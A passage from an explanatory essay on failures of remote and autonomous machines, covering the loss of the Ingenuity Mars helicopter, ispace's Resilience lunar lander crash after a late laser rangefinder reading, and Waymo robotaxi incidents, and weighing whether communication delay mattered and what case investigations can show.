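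The team had some warning before that flight. According to SpaceNews, Ingenuity's chief engineer, Travis Brown, said navigation was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, though still within the range of earlier flights. On Flight 71, the same problem triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down while moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times the speed its designers had allowed for, but did not appear to be damaged.

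The operators then planned Flight 72 as a short vertical hop to find out where Ingenuity was. A hop was more cautious than a long flight, but the helicopter still needed an accurate estimate of its speed to land safely. The emergency landing on Flight 71 had the same weakness, because it relied on the navigation system whose failure had made it necessary. The operators could have left the helicopter on the ground, but that would also have ended its flights.

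Investigators are still unsure what happened in the flight's final moments. They first suspected that the blades had struck the sand, but now think that the forces of the landing bent and broke them. Wear or hidden damage from Flight 71 may also have caused the blades to fail just before touchdown. The helicopter had stopped transmitting by the time it landed, and pictures of the damage did not reach Earth until six days later.

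The investigation recommended navigation systems that work over featureless ground and better handling of flight data when something goes wrong. Research on a larger Mars helicopter was already addressing a related weakness, the assumption that the ground is flat. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) presents a navigation method that does not make this assumption. This should help over cliffs and steep ripples, but a camera still needs visible features to track.

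### A height reading that came too late

Resilience, a lunar lander from the Japanese company ispace, crashed on 6 June 2025. It used a laser rangefinder to measure its distance from the ground. ispace (2025) concluded that a fault in this sensor delayed the first valid readings, so the lander did not slow down enough. The company ruled out the landing software, the engines and the power supply as causes. It also found no sign that the sensor was mounted at the wrong angle or that the lander had tilted abnormally.

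ispace's most likely explanation is that the sensor deteriorated during the flight or had never performed as well as expected. The ground may have reflected too little laser light, or the lander may have been moving too fast for the sensor, according to Payload's *ispace Blames Faulty Hardware for Failed Lunar Landing*. The supplier of the rangefinder on ispace's previous lander had stopped making it, so the model on Resilience was flying for the first time.

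Seradata's *Hakuto-R M2 'Resilience' crashes on Moon after laser rangefinder fault* reports that the first reading came less than 900 m above the surface, when the lander was falling at 66 m/s instead of the planned 44 m/s. To stop from speed v within height h, a lander has to slow down at an average rate of

v² / (2h)

To stop at the surface from a height of 900 m, the lander had to slow at 1.1 m/s² from the planned speed, or 2.4 m/s² from the actual one. Because the engine also had to counter the Moon's gravity of 1.6 m/s², it needed to provide 4.0 m/s² instead of 2.7. In the last data received, the lander was at 193 m and still falling at 42 m/s, which implies that it had slowed at an average of only about 1.8 m/s² since 900 m.

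Despite the signal delay, controllers on Earth had enough time to notice a missing reading and send a command. A signal's round trip to the Moon takes 2.56 seconds, and the descent from 3 km was planned to take about two minutes, according to Spaceflight Now's *ispace's Resilience lander crash lands on the Moon*. But the controllers had no valid height reading either, so they could not tell how hard the lander needed to brake. Once the reading arrived, the lander's computer could react to it faster than the controllers could. The lander could not simply wait for more information, because hovering uses fuel.

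ispace's first lander had crashed in 2023 after its software miscalculated its height. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that the company stressed the difference between that software failure and the new hardware failure. The distinction matters for repairs, but the two landers also had something in common. Neither had a camera system that could have provided an independent check on its height.

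ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) lists seven recommendations from a later review that covered more than the sensor. They include choosing suppliers more carefully, testing more, improving fault detection and recovery, and adding terrain-relative navigation, which locates a lander by matching camera images with a map. ispace plans to install such a system, combine testing and flight operations in one unit, and set up a committee to assess technical risks independently of management strategy. It had earlier estimated that new sensors and additional tests would cost up to 1.5 billion yen (about $10 million) for its next two missions.

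### Whether a faster reply would have helped

One way to separate the causes is to imagine each event with the same people, sensors and software but no communication delay.

| Case | Main failure | Likely effect of removing the link delay |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | too few assistants for the number of requests | almost none, because cars waited for people |
| Austin | wrong human answer | none that the evidence suggests |
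| Ingenuity | too few visible features to estimate speed | uncertain, because a pilot would have had about 12 seconds and the same poor pictures |
| Resilience | late height readings | little, because controllers lacked the same readings |

Delay still affected the designs. Ingenuity needed automatic navigation because nobody on Earth could fly it in real time, and Resilience needed a computer that could brake without instructions from Earth. More reliable sensing could have saved both machines despite the delay. In San Francisco and Austin, the link was fast enough for advice, and the failures came from how Waymo used its assistants.

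### What a case report can establish

An investigation can prove that a type of failure is possible. The Austin investigation showed that a human check can miss a car's mistake. Investigators with suitable data can also rule out causes, as ispace did with the engines.

But researchers cannot tell from individual cases how often a failure happens. Koopman notes that most of the school bus reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras that automatically record violations. Reports from Atlanta depend on someone noticing the car. A city with no reports may have safer cars, fewer cameras or less attentive witnesses. To calculate an error rate, researchers would also need to know how many times Waymo's cars stopped correctly for a school bus and how many questions assistants answered correctly.

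Counts of known incidents differ by source. Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations related to the software fault, while Austin's school district documented 19 violations. NHTSA keeps its own total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo told reporters in November that it had received no citations since March. But that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation.

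The investigators' independence varies too. The NTSB does not operate robotaxis, but Waymo, JPL and ispace each investigated their own machines. They know these machines best and have the most data, but also have an interest in how the public sees the failure. Two academics chaired ispace's external task force, which had members from three space agencies. Its 12 listed members also included ispace's chief technology officer and several others with positions at the company.

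Hindsight can make earlier warnings look clearer than they were. The emergency landing on Flight 71 now looks like a reason not to fly again, but the operators knew that Ingenuity had completed dozens of successful flights. A fair judgement of their decision would compare it with other occasions when the helicopter had trouble navigating but landed safely.

Finding the cause of a failure does not prove that the remedy works. Waymo could test its blackout alert by simulating a surge of requests and measuring how long the cars wait. For the school bus problem, it could mix recorded scenes with known answers into assistants' normal work and count the mistakes.
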